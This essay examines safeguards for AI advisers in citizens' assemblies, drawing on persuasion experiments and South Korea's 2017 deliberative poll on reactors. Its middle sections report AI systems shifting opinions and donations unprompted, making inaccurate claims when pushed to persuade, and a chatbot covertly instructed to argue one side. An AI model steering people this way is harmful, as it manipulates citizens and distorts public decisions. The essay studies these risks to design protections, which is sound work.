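# Balanced briefing, rival advisers and randomized presentation as safeguards when AI informs public deliberation

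## What are balanced briefing, rival advisers and randomized presentation?

Balanced briefing, rival advisers and randomized presentation are safeguards for public deliberation, meant to stop whoever informs a group of citizens from also deciding what the group concludes. In balanced briefing, every participant gets the same material, which people with opposing interests have reviewed beforehand. Rival advisers argue against each other in front of the participants. In randomized presentation, organisers randomly choose which wording each participant sees, and in what order.

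Suppose a government cannot decide whether to build a new nuclear power plant and asks 100 citizens, picked by lottery, to advise it. They meet over several weekends, read a briefing, hear engineers and campaigners, talk in small groups and vote at the end. Each table has a screen where they can ask an AI system about the plant, as often and in as much detail as they like. Few of the 100 know what a reactor costs or where the spent fuel goes, but the system can tell them. The system is a capable adviser, meaning an AI system that has more information about the issue than the citizens it advises and can shift their views if it, or whoever runs it, tries to.

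Governments have already done this without the screens. Fishkin's *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* describes two Deliberative Polls on nuclear power. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, brief them, put them into moderated discussion with access to competing experts, and survey them again. Japan's government sponsored one in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, in which participants chose among several energy plans, including one that gave up nuclear power altogether. South Korea used one in 2017 to decide whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin Gori 5 and 6.

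### Why a panel depends on information that others choose

The 100 citizens form a mini-public, a group chosen by lot to learn about and discuss a public question. Deliberative Polls and citizens' assemblies are two kinds of mini-public. *Citizens' assemblies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes an assembly as roughly 50 to 150 people who first learn, then discuss, then decide. Citizens' juries are smaller, quicker and much cheaper, costing about £84,000 on average against £758,000 for an assembly. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* reports that over 1,000 assemblies and juries have been held worldwide.

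Ordinary people picked by lottery have little reason to have studied nuclear power, because studying it takes time and one person's vote or opinion will hardly ever change the policy. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* gives this problem as the reason for the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Fishkin says the aim is to find out what the public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions. Those conditions include accurate, evidence-based considerations for and against each proposal.

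But someone other than the panel has to supply those considerations, because panel members arrive knowing little and leave a few weekends later with views that rest largely on what the organisers gave them. They can ask for more, and a good design lets them question experts, because no briefing anticipates every concern. But they have to suspect that something is missing before they can ask for it. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), an experiment on city planning, cast its participants as citizens of a fictitious city, copied the information materials, gaps included, from real planning documents, and randomly varied how people learned about the project. The design of that shared information affected what people retained and how they then used an AI dialogue partner. So an AI system that answers questions can't be relied on to fill the gaps in a briefing, since the briefing has already influenced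 the questions.

AI systems have begun to take on parts of this work. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* collects 50 uses from 22 countries, mostly pilots and one-off efforts. The most common are tools that sort and summarise contributions, chatbots that answer questions, and translation. The closest case to the nuclear panel is a German mini-public on local democracy, described in Blank's *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (2026). Its members could question a chatbot whenever they liked, and the organisers had filled the chatbot's database with what the experts told the panel. The English district of Kirklees has a public chatbot on climate solutions. According to the University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026), software retrieves relevant passages from a selected set of documents, and a language model uses them to write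 the answer. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, tried generative AI in a Finnish assembly on energy consumption, for tasks such as formulating questions to experts and editing the citizens' final statement. Some proposals go further. Tessler, Evans and colleagues, in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), think an AI "expert on tap" is increasingly feasible, working either from balanced material that people have checked in advance or from a web search. The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* considers letting a language model produce the briefing itself.

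### Five ways to steer without lying

An adviser can shift people's opinions considerably using only true statements, so fact-checking would not be enough to protect the panel.

The simplest method is to select facts. The system can answer a question about safety with the accident record of reactors now running and leave out waste. It can answer a question about cost with the builder's estimate and leave out how earlier estimates turned out. Some selection is unavoidable. Tessler and colleagues list picking the most relevant facts from a vast body of knowledge among the technical challenges for any such assistant, and the two sides in a nuclear dispute will disagree about which facts are relevant.

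An adviser can also omit options. If it presents the choice as one between a nuclear plant and a gas plant, a member who would have preferred offshore wind or home insulation never gets to consider those options. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who favour AI-assisted deliberation, say a technology violates people's autonomy when it narrows their available actions without their knowledge. An omitted option is harder to notice than a slanted fact, because every answer about nuclear and gas may be complete and fair.

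A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. The same reactor can be described as a climate measure, a public debt that lasts for decades, or a large building site next to a particular village. All three descriptions are accurate, and a member who has heard only the first will probably think about emissions.

People's judgments can also change only because of which item or speaker came first or last, which researchers call an order effect. An adviser that always presents the benefits before the risks may lead to a different vote from one that presents the same text with the risks first.

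Finally, volume matters. The system can write six paragraphs for one side and a line for the other, or write so much about everything that members give up. According to Enríquez and colleagues, people fall back on party cues, emotional reactions and group identity when policy information exceeds their attention and working memory.

An AI system can influence a group's decision without trying to and without saying anything false. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 879 people, in groups of three, had five minutes of text chat to discuss how to divide money among three charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. In many of the discussions, an AI facilitator helped the conversation along but had no charity to promote. Yet people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less under one style of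 facilitation, and 3.8 points less under another, than people in groups without AI did. The transcripts suggest this happened because the facilitators kept summarising and restating the splits that members had proposed, including outlying ones, and the repetition made stray suggestions look like serious candidates.

The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. Still, gaps that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests, and the researchers were comparing only nine charities under two facilitators, so luck probably doesn't explain them. In the same experiments, the team also ran ordinary 2025 models with a minimal prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three humans together wrote about 116. Participants liked Claude 4.5 Haiku, the least talkative of the three models, least.

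### What each safeguard assumes

Vetting means having people with opposing interests review and correct material before participants see it. For the nuclear panel, a board might include a reactor builder, a wind developer, an anti-nuclear group and someone from the finance ministry. Each checks the draft briefing for slant against its own position and has reason to be thorough. Fishkin asks for the strongest evidence-based arguments on both sides of every proposal. He also wants a balanced board to vet the proposals as well as the text, which gives the board a chance to notice a missing option. Vetting assumes that opposing interests will catch bias before it reaches the panel, but this can only hold for interests represented on the board. Organisers therefore have to decide beforehand what counts as a side, or a position entitled to a hearing. If nobody on the board cares about insulation,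 a briefing that omits it will seem balanced to everyone present. Vetting also requires a fixed text, such as a printed briefing, but the AI system the panel uses composes a new answer to every question.

With rival advisers, organisers assign two or more AI systems to different sides and let them argue before the same citizens. If the system arguing for the plant omits the cost of dismantling it, the other can point this out within seconds, faster than any board could. Researchers in AI safety have proposed debate between systems for a related purpose, to help people supervise AI whose work they cannot check unaided. Tessler and colleagues consider the evidence for debate promising but unsettled. Rival advising assumes that opponents will expose each other's omissions, so each system must be able to detect them and have an incentive to point them out. Citizens must also be able to tell a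 sound rebuttal from a merely fluent one, which is a lot to ask of people who were given advisers because they lack expertise. Two advocates may also benefit from the same omission, as when advocates for nuclear and gas both do better if nobody mentions wind.

In randomized presentation, organisers prepare several versions of the same content and assign them to members at random. For example, reading about risks last might move a member four points against the plant on a 100-point scale, while reading about them first moves a member four points in favour. If half the panel gets each order, the two effects cancel in the average. Nobody has to detect the effect, measure it or agree that it exists, which makes the method especially attractive when the adviser is more skilled than its supervisors. The method assumes that steering which varies at random will cancel. Anything constant across the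 versions does not cancel, so a fact missing from all of them stays missing. Randomization also corrects only the average. Each of the 100 members has still been pushed in one direction or the other, and they then talk to one another.

### Three standards of success

People who ask whether a safeguard works may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that participants end up better informed. This is the easiest standard to test, by asking questions before and after, and AI advisers can do well on it. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) had people research two randomly assigned topics, kept two other topics for comparison, and found that using AI raised knowledge as much as searching online did. But a member of the nuclear panel could score higher by learning ten true facts that all favour the plant.

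A stricter standard is that the adviser should have little net effect on the outcome. The adviser can still have influence, since people who learn something should sometimes change their minds, but the panel's verdict should be close to the one it would have reached with equally good information and no lean. Nobody can observe that second verdict, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses past Deliberative Polls as a stand-in. 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six AI models, most of them about policy proposals and a control group about travel. The study compared their average shifts of opinion on 65 proposals with the shifts in four earlier Deliberative Polls. The policy conversations tended to move people in the same direction as the polls had, and the travel conversations did not. However, the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans,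 while the AI conversations left it about the same. The comparison is ingenious, but it inherits any slant in the polls' own briefings, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that a similar shift may come from a very different process.

The third standard is that the losing side accepts the process as fair. Political scientists call this losers' consent, and *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) makes strengthening it an explicit goal. It may be the most important standard for a nuclear plant, because opponents who think the panel was rigged will keep fighting in court and protesting at the site. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which citizens were more willing to accept even unfavourable outcomes when they believed the process was fair and inclusive. But that research measures perceived fairness, and a process can look fairer than it is.

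The safeguards serve these standards to different degrees. Vetting does most for the third, because a camp has less to complain about afterwards if its own representative approved the briefing. Randomization addresses the second, but it can do so without teaching anyone anything. Rival advisers could inform the panel thoroughly, but the outcome could still depend on which system argues better.

Meeting one standard also gives little assurance of meeting the others. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues found that participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators influenced where the money went. Many of those who preferred an AI facilitator praised it for making sure that everyone was heard, but in the transcripts, the three members of a group shared the talking no more evenly with an AI facilitator than without one.

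## How far can an AI adviser move the people it advises?

The facilitators in the charity experiment shifted donations without being asked to. Models move people much further when researchers ask them to persuade, and in written conversation the best models are now more persuasive than world-class debaters.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their support for one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for that position, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted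 with an AI about a non-political topic, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups.

The AI persuaders were leading models of 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from information. Their human rivals were ordinary people from an online survey pool, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from the world championships, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. To give the experts a fair chance, the researchers let the debaters choose their issues, research them beforehand and practise on real participants, with bonuses of £1,000 at stake.

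AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. In the first two experiments it moved opinions by about 14 points on average. Its lead was 6.0 points over the elite debaters and 5.9 over the canvassers, and no individual human persuader did better than the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. If half of the 100 members of the nuclear panel began against the plant and reacted as these participants did, a system arguing for the plant would win over 24 of the 50, and human advocates would win over 12 to 17.

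The researchers next gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The debaters still trailed the AI by about four points.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for talking with AI.

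### Why AI had the advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the coached debaters with an AI that had to write at human length and speed. It sent about 55 words per message instead of 294 and waited about a minute and a half before each reply instead of answering within a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from how much it can write in the time available than from any special insight into the person it is talking to.

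The constraint also cut the number of checkable factual claims, which researchers call claim density or information density, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for nearly 90% of the variation in how far each group moved people. Participants also rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

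The constraint changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and the link between the number of claims and persuasion across the groups is a correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why more claims would persuade people more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. That would worry a panel's organisers most, because members would be responding to the length of the list rather than its content.

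Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues had found the pattern earlier, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. The most effective persuasion strategy the researchers tested was telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence. A basic instruction to persuade moved people by about 8.3 points, and the instruction to supply information moved them by almost 11, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and it didn't require a large model. A small open model was at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model, trained to predict which reply would persuade best, chose among a dozen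 or more of its drafts.

At the same time, Lin and colleagues published a study in *Nature* on voters' preferences between candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Of the 27 rhetorical strategies the models used, supplying facts was among the best predictors of persuasion. When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

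The effects in that study varied a lot with the question. The model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the model supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among opposition voters in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. It also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had firm opinions about Trump by late summer 2024, but few people have them about psychedelics law. Reactor costs and spent fuel storage are more like psychedelics law in this respect, so a nuclear panel should expect effects nearer the top of this range.

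Later research complicates the idea that more claims mean more persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. A conversation with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. But when they used the information prompt from the *Science* paper, it brought no overall gain across the first four models. GPT-4.1 moved people by 12.7 points with the prompt and 17.1 without it. This doesn't refute the link between claims and persuasion, because telling a model to use information doesn't guarantee that it makes more claims. It does mean that organisers can't judge how persuasive an adviser is by reading its instructions.

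The other study, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a model that argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.8 when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. The effect didn't detectably weaken in another condition, where the model wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2.

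The two findings about quantity may be compatible. When Hackenburg and colleagues cut the number of claims by two thirds, persuasion fell by about four points. If persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, as their analysis assumes, a cut of one third should reduce it by about a point and a half. Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. Their study does establish that relevant evidence matters and that a fairly short reply can contain enough of it.

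Newer models seem to make more checkable claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion prompt from the *Science* paper and counted 2.01 such claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, though this wasn't a controlled comparison.

### More persuasive, less accurate

In the *Science* experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of more than 466,000 claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to focus on information. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points on average, and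 by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Such combinations made about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions.

False claims don't appear to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. David Rand, who co-wrote both December 2025 papers, suggested to Science News that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of good ones and starts using worse ones. If so, an adviser trying to steer the nuclear panel would gain little by lying, and a rule against false statements would do little to reduce its influence.

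The people in these conversations were poor at noticing errors. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. If panel members rated an adviser as informative, that would therefore be very weak evidence that it had told them the truth.

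Audiences may be somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones when the persuader is human. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders won agreement clearly more often for true claims than for false ones. The gap was smaller for AI persuaders and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With fewer than 150 trials for each kind of persuader, this difference between humans and AI could easily be chance.

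### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in the American election experiment remained after a month, and in the *Science* experiments the share was between 36% and 42%. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same issues again, five to ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the charity conversations, they found no remaining effect on donations. They hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than earlier ones.

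The decay is much more reassuring about public opinion at large than about a panel. Members of a mini-public vote at the end of the process, perhaps an hour after their last question to the adviser, and the government acts on that vote. By the time their opinions drift back, the decision may be hard to reverse. Organisers could close the adviser some time before the vote, but on these figures more than a third of the effect would remain even after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues also do not know whether repeated conversations, such as members would have over several weekends, sustain or increase the effect.

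### Briefings work the same way

An adviser persuades largely by supplying a lot of plausible, relevant information. A good briefing does the same, so an adviser that offered no facts would be fairly safe but useless.

Costello and colleagues found that a model instructed to inform rather than persuade reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much as one instructed to persuade. In a second experiment, a single written message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, though the *Science* experiments found a clearer advantage for conversation over a fixed message.

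All this makes it hard to tell from a shift in opinion whether an adviser has informed people or steered them. The question is easy to answer for conspiracy theories, since the theories were mostly false and the evidence against them mostly true, but not for political choices. When Lin and colleagues randomly assigned models to opposing candidates, both sides gained support. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the model argued against whatever position the participant already held, and it still persuaded. These experiments measure persuasive strength, meaning how far an advocate moves its audience on average, whatever the merits of its case. A panel would move toward supporting the reactor after hearing thirty-seven claims for it and toward opposing it after hearing thirty-seven against, and in both cases members would feel that they had learned a lot. Rand says in Waldron's account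 that arguments from accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

Organisers could directly limit how much the adviser writes by holding it to 55 words and a 90-second wait, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. This is easy to impose and doesn't require anyone to judge what the adviser writes. But it would only bring the adviser down to the level of a coached world-class debater, who still moves people by about ten points in a quarter of an hour. Members would also get about a third as many facts per conversation, even though the tool is there to supply them. The limit also doesn't control which facts the adviser picks, and if anything that choice matters more when there is room for only twelve.

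### From paid chats to a citizens' panel

The largest challenge to these numbers comes from a field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions in the group vary). A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the corresponding shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

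The stealthy chatbot failed partly because it had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the chatbot typically gave it about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues seem right to conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion in ordinary life.

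A citizens' panel removes this obstacle because its members have come to discuss the nuclear plant, so nearly every question they ask gives the adviser a chance to influence them. In a smaller test closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about half the size of the open conversation's effect, on a different topic. It may be the best available estimate of how far a slanted adviser could move people who think they are only getting information, because the comparison is with a balanced adviser and not with a chat about something else.

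Other differences between the experiments and a real panel are harder to weigh. The participants were paid online volunteers, and some may have cared little about the issue. Panel members spend whole weekends on their issue, which should give them stronger reasons to check what they hear, but also more time with the adviser. In nearly all the conversations, the researchers had told the model to persuade. A panel's organisers would presumably tell it to be fair, though a model can influence people without being told to persuade them. Face-to-face conversation might favour human experts more than text does. Hackenburg and colleagues also barred people from pasting in prepared text, whereas an expert witness could use prepared notes.

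The most important difference from a panel is that participants in these experiments faced the persuader alone. Nobody else was there to mention the dismantling costs or say that the last three plants had opened late. In a panel, a member who has heard a one-sided case discusses it with people who have other concerns and information, and one of them may know the missing fact. That should weaken the adviser's influence if the members have consulted different sources. If they have all consulted the same system, each may bring the same selection of facts, and hearing it from several people could make it more convincing. None of these persuasion experiments included a group discussion, so they can't show which effect is larger.

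## How do deliberative polls balance their briefing materials, and what does the balance achieve?

Deliberative Polls rely on a vetted briefing to keep one-sided accounts from dominating the discussion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab counts more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

### From the first survey to the last

Organisers first survey a random sample, before sending anyone anything to read. The survey records people's initial opinions and shows whether those who later attend resemble those who don't, in their opinions as well as in age or sex.

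The organisers then need a draft briefing, which Fishkin wants built around specific proposals. His example comes from a class at Berkeley in which the physicist Saul Perlmutter had students deliberate about gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. The briefing's argument in favour was that gene drives could suppress mosquitoes, which by some estimates kill more than 700,000 people a year. Its arguments against were that this might remove a food source for other species and that insects that cross borders are difficult to oversee. Fishkin also recommends a filmed version, so that people who read less easily can take part fully.

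An advisory committee of people with different views on the issue reviews the draft briefing materials for balance and accuracy. The organisers send the finished version to participants and publish it so outsiders can check it too.

At the event, the organisers randomly divide participants into small groups. A moderator keeps the discussion civil and stops anyone from dominating it, but supplies no information. Each group agrees on questions, and all the groups then meet to put them to competing experts. Shortly before South Korea's 2017 poll, Fishkin advised the country in *Why deliberative polling?*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article, that experts should only answer the groups' questions and not give speeches. This lets participants choose the topics, although experts may still steer them with their answers.

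At the end, participants answer the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire. They don't have to agree on a verdict, and Fishkin thinks this reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Ideally the organisers also survey a control group that didn't deliberate, in case the news has changed people's views.

Opinions can change a lot during a deliberative poll. In a 2011 poll on Korean unification, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. But a slanted briefing might also produce a large shift, so a shift shows what a better-informed public would think only if the information was balanced.

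### What a committee member can demand

Fishkin's criteria don't specify who appoints the advisory committee, whether a single member can block a sentence, or what happens if the members can't agree. The poll's organisers have to settle these questions.

If the members can strike out sentences, they will remove slanted ones, but they can also remove true ones that hurt their own side. Letting them add sentences allows them to repair omissions, but it makes the document longer, and the two sides may keep answering each other indefinitely.

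Members can also walk out. Organisers want both camps to endorse the briefing, because a document approved by only one camp will convince few people in the other. A major stakeholder therefore has something close to a veto, whatever the rules are.

### The dispute over South Korea's briefing

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017, promising to move the country away from nuclear power. He halted construction of the reactors Shin Gori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, an online collection of cases of public participation, they were then 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. After an outcry, Moon agreed to let a deliberative poll decide. A nine-member commission surveyed about 20,000 citizens and selected 500, of whom 471 took part to the end.

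The commission's members were supposed to be neutral, and the two camps wrote much of the briefing themselves, so the commission differed from the kind of advisory committee Fishkin recommends. The 70-page briefing had four chapters. The commission wrote one on the procedure and another on nuclear power in general, and each camp then wrote one making its case. Half the copies, chosen at random, had the two camps' chapters in reverse order.

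Citizens' Action, a coalition that wanted the reactors scrapped, represented one camp, and an industry association and the Korean Nuclear Society represented the other. In early August, Citizens' Action complained that the commission was announcing schedules and agendas without consulting either camp. The commission then set up a council to meet with both.

Joo, Lee and Park (2019), in *A Study on Developing Public Deliberation Committees*, a Korean-language evaluation from Hanyang University, describe what went wrong with the briefing booklet. Each camp was supposed to write a draft and review the other's, after which experts would check both and the commission would inspect the result. Participants were to receive the booklet at their orientation on 16 September, but the council met three times without agreeing on the drafts. The camps were also supposed to nominate the experts, but Citizens'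 Action wouldn't accept a check of its arguments, so the commission chose ten specialists itself and limited them to checking the data and sources that the camps cited.

The day before the orientation, Citizens' Action threatened to withdraw from the whole process. Participants got the booklet on 28 September, which left them about two weeks to study it instead of the usual four.

The pro-construction delegation was furious that its opponents had changed their text. In *Guarantee the Right to Know of the Public and the Participants* (2017), it said they had rewritten nearly half of it after seeing the delegation's own, which it compared to resitting an exam with the answer sheet in hand. A verification committee that audited the poll also found that the anti-nuclear camp had submitted its text late and revised it after reading the other side's. The commission had no legal means to stop this.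 Answering an opponent's actual arguments may well make a briefing more useful, but both camps should get the chance to do it.

The camps had agreed that if they couldn't settle a disputed passage, the objection would appear beside it as a note. The commission also planned to label claims that failed mutual checking as the view of one side, according to *Citizens' Action Must Show Courtesy to the Participants* (2017), another statement by the delegation. But when the booklet came out, the Korean Nuclear Society reported in *Regret over Deliberation Materials That Broke with Principle and Fairness* (2017) that its camp had raised 19 objections, and that the opponents had accepted two, printed notes on five and left the other twelve passages unchanged.

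These figures come from one party, but the society also published the disputed passages. They show how little a check of data and sources can settle. Citizens' Action had written that electricity prices in Japan rose by 4% for households and 16% for industry between 2010 and 2014. The society put the increases at 25% and 38%. The lower figures came from converting the prices into dollars during a period when the yen lost value, so a specialist who only compared them with their source could have approved them.

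A disagreement about evacuation was similar. Citizens' Action cited a simulation in which getting everyone at least 20 kilometres from the neighbouring Kori plant took more than 22 hours, assuming that 1.7 million people left by car without traffic control. The society cited an estimate of five and a half hours for about 158,000 people, with the main roads under control. Participants needed to know these assumptions to interpret either figure, and a note beside the passage could have included them.

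The camps were still disputing facts at the final forum in October. Experts contradicted each other about cancer near nuclear plants and about whether the country would have enough electricity without new reactors. Citizens' Action reported that participants eventually asked to establish who was right before going on. The verification committee concluded that the commission had skipped the first step, an agreement on basic facts, which had left participants vulnerable to each camp's communication strategy.

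59.5% of the participants voted to finish the reactors, and 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. Moon accepted both recommendations. The winning side's delegation still complained about unverified data in its statement of 20 October 2017.

### Does reading or talking change people's minds?

A biased briefing could do a lot of damage if people change their minds mostly while reading, because other participants have less opportunity to correct it then than during discussion. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of reading and discussion, with mixed results.

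Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), followed a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer think much of the deliberation took place in the jurors' own heads as they learned about the issue. However, this was a single jury, and Fishkin argues that even juries of 25 or so are too small to evaluate changes in opinion statistically. People who have just learned a lot may also have less room to change by the time the discussion starts.

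Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), had a stronger design because they built a randomized experiment into a Deliberative Poll. In March 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend considering whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone got the briefing materials in advance. Half the small groups discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the first session, when they had discussed only one issue, and again at the end.

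Farrar and colleagues measured opinions on revenue sharing on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores meant preferring voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to full local control. By the end of the first session, the people who had discussed revenue sharing had moved up by 0.313, while those who had discussed the airport had barely moved (−0.012). (One sentence in the working paper assigns these figures to the wrong groups, but the surrounding text makes clear which is which.) The airport group moved up by 0.318 when it discussed revenue sharing later in the weekend.

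The results for the airport were different. Both halves had become less favourable to expansion by the first questionnaire on site, by 0.168 among those who had discussed it and 0.085 among those who hadn't. The difference between the halves could easily be chance, and neither changed much after that. Farrar and colleagues suspect that the airport was already too familiar. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Much of this change seems to have happened at home, as people read the briefing or talked with family and colleagues.

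The revenue-sharing result suggests that the briefing document does not cause most of the change in opinion. The airport group had received the same pages on revenue sharing, but its views hardly changed until it discussed the topic. Its members may not have absorbed those pages, since their score on factual questions about revenue sharing rose by only 6.3 percentage points before that discussion, compared with 40.4 points for the group that discussed revenue sharing first.

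But the sessions combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, and Farrar and colleagues can't say how much each contributed, so their result doesn't show that talking matters more than information. They also cite Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), who found that participants who knew the most at the end tended to have changed their views the most. This correlation could mean that learning changes minds, or that people who are open to changing their minds also pay more attention.

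The studies agree better if absorbing information matters more than just receiving it. The Australian jurors changed during a phase devoted to learning, and the New Haven participants learned most about what they had just worked through together. If so, a vetted document protects participants only partly, because much of what they absorb may come from live answers that no committee has reviewed beforehand.

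The document still influences what people ask, as the city-planning experiment suggested. None of these studies compared a balanced briefing with a slanted one, so we can't tell from them how much the balance itself changes the outcome. A nuclear plant may fall between the two New Haven issues, since people have heard plenty about nuclear accidents but very little about reactor financing.

### Why participants' ratings prove little

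In South Korea, 90.4% of participants rated the process as fair overall, and the commission cited this as evidence that it was fair. But participants can only judge what they have seen. They can notice that one chapter is much longer than the other, or that one side's experts get more time, but not that the materials omit a fact they have never heard of.

A later Korean case shows how far participants' ratings can diverge from other judgments. In 2020 a government committee organised a public deliberation on spent nuclear fuel. Asia Business Daily reported that the committee's chair resigned, saying the process had broken down because the committee didn't represent the relevant interests, and that two more members followed. Yet the same newspaper's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"* reported that 96.1% of the citizens who took part called the materials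 helpful, although a briefing can be helpful and still leave things out.

Joo and colleagues interviewed a participant from the 2017 poll who thought the materials contained only the essentials. The participant said younger people could look up what was missing, but older people would have found that hard. If so, the people who depend most on the briefing are also the least able to say what is wrong with it.

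A defender of Deliberative Polls can reply that participants don't need to certify the balance, because stakeholders who know the subject and can refuse their approval do so before the event. Publishing the briefing materials then lets everyone else look for mistakes.

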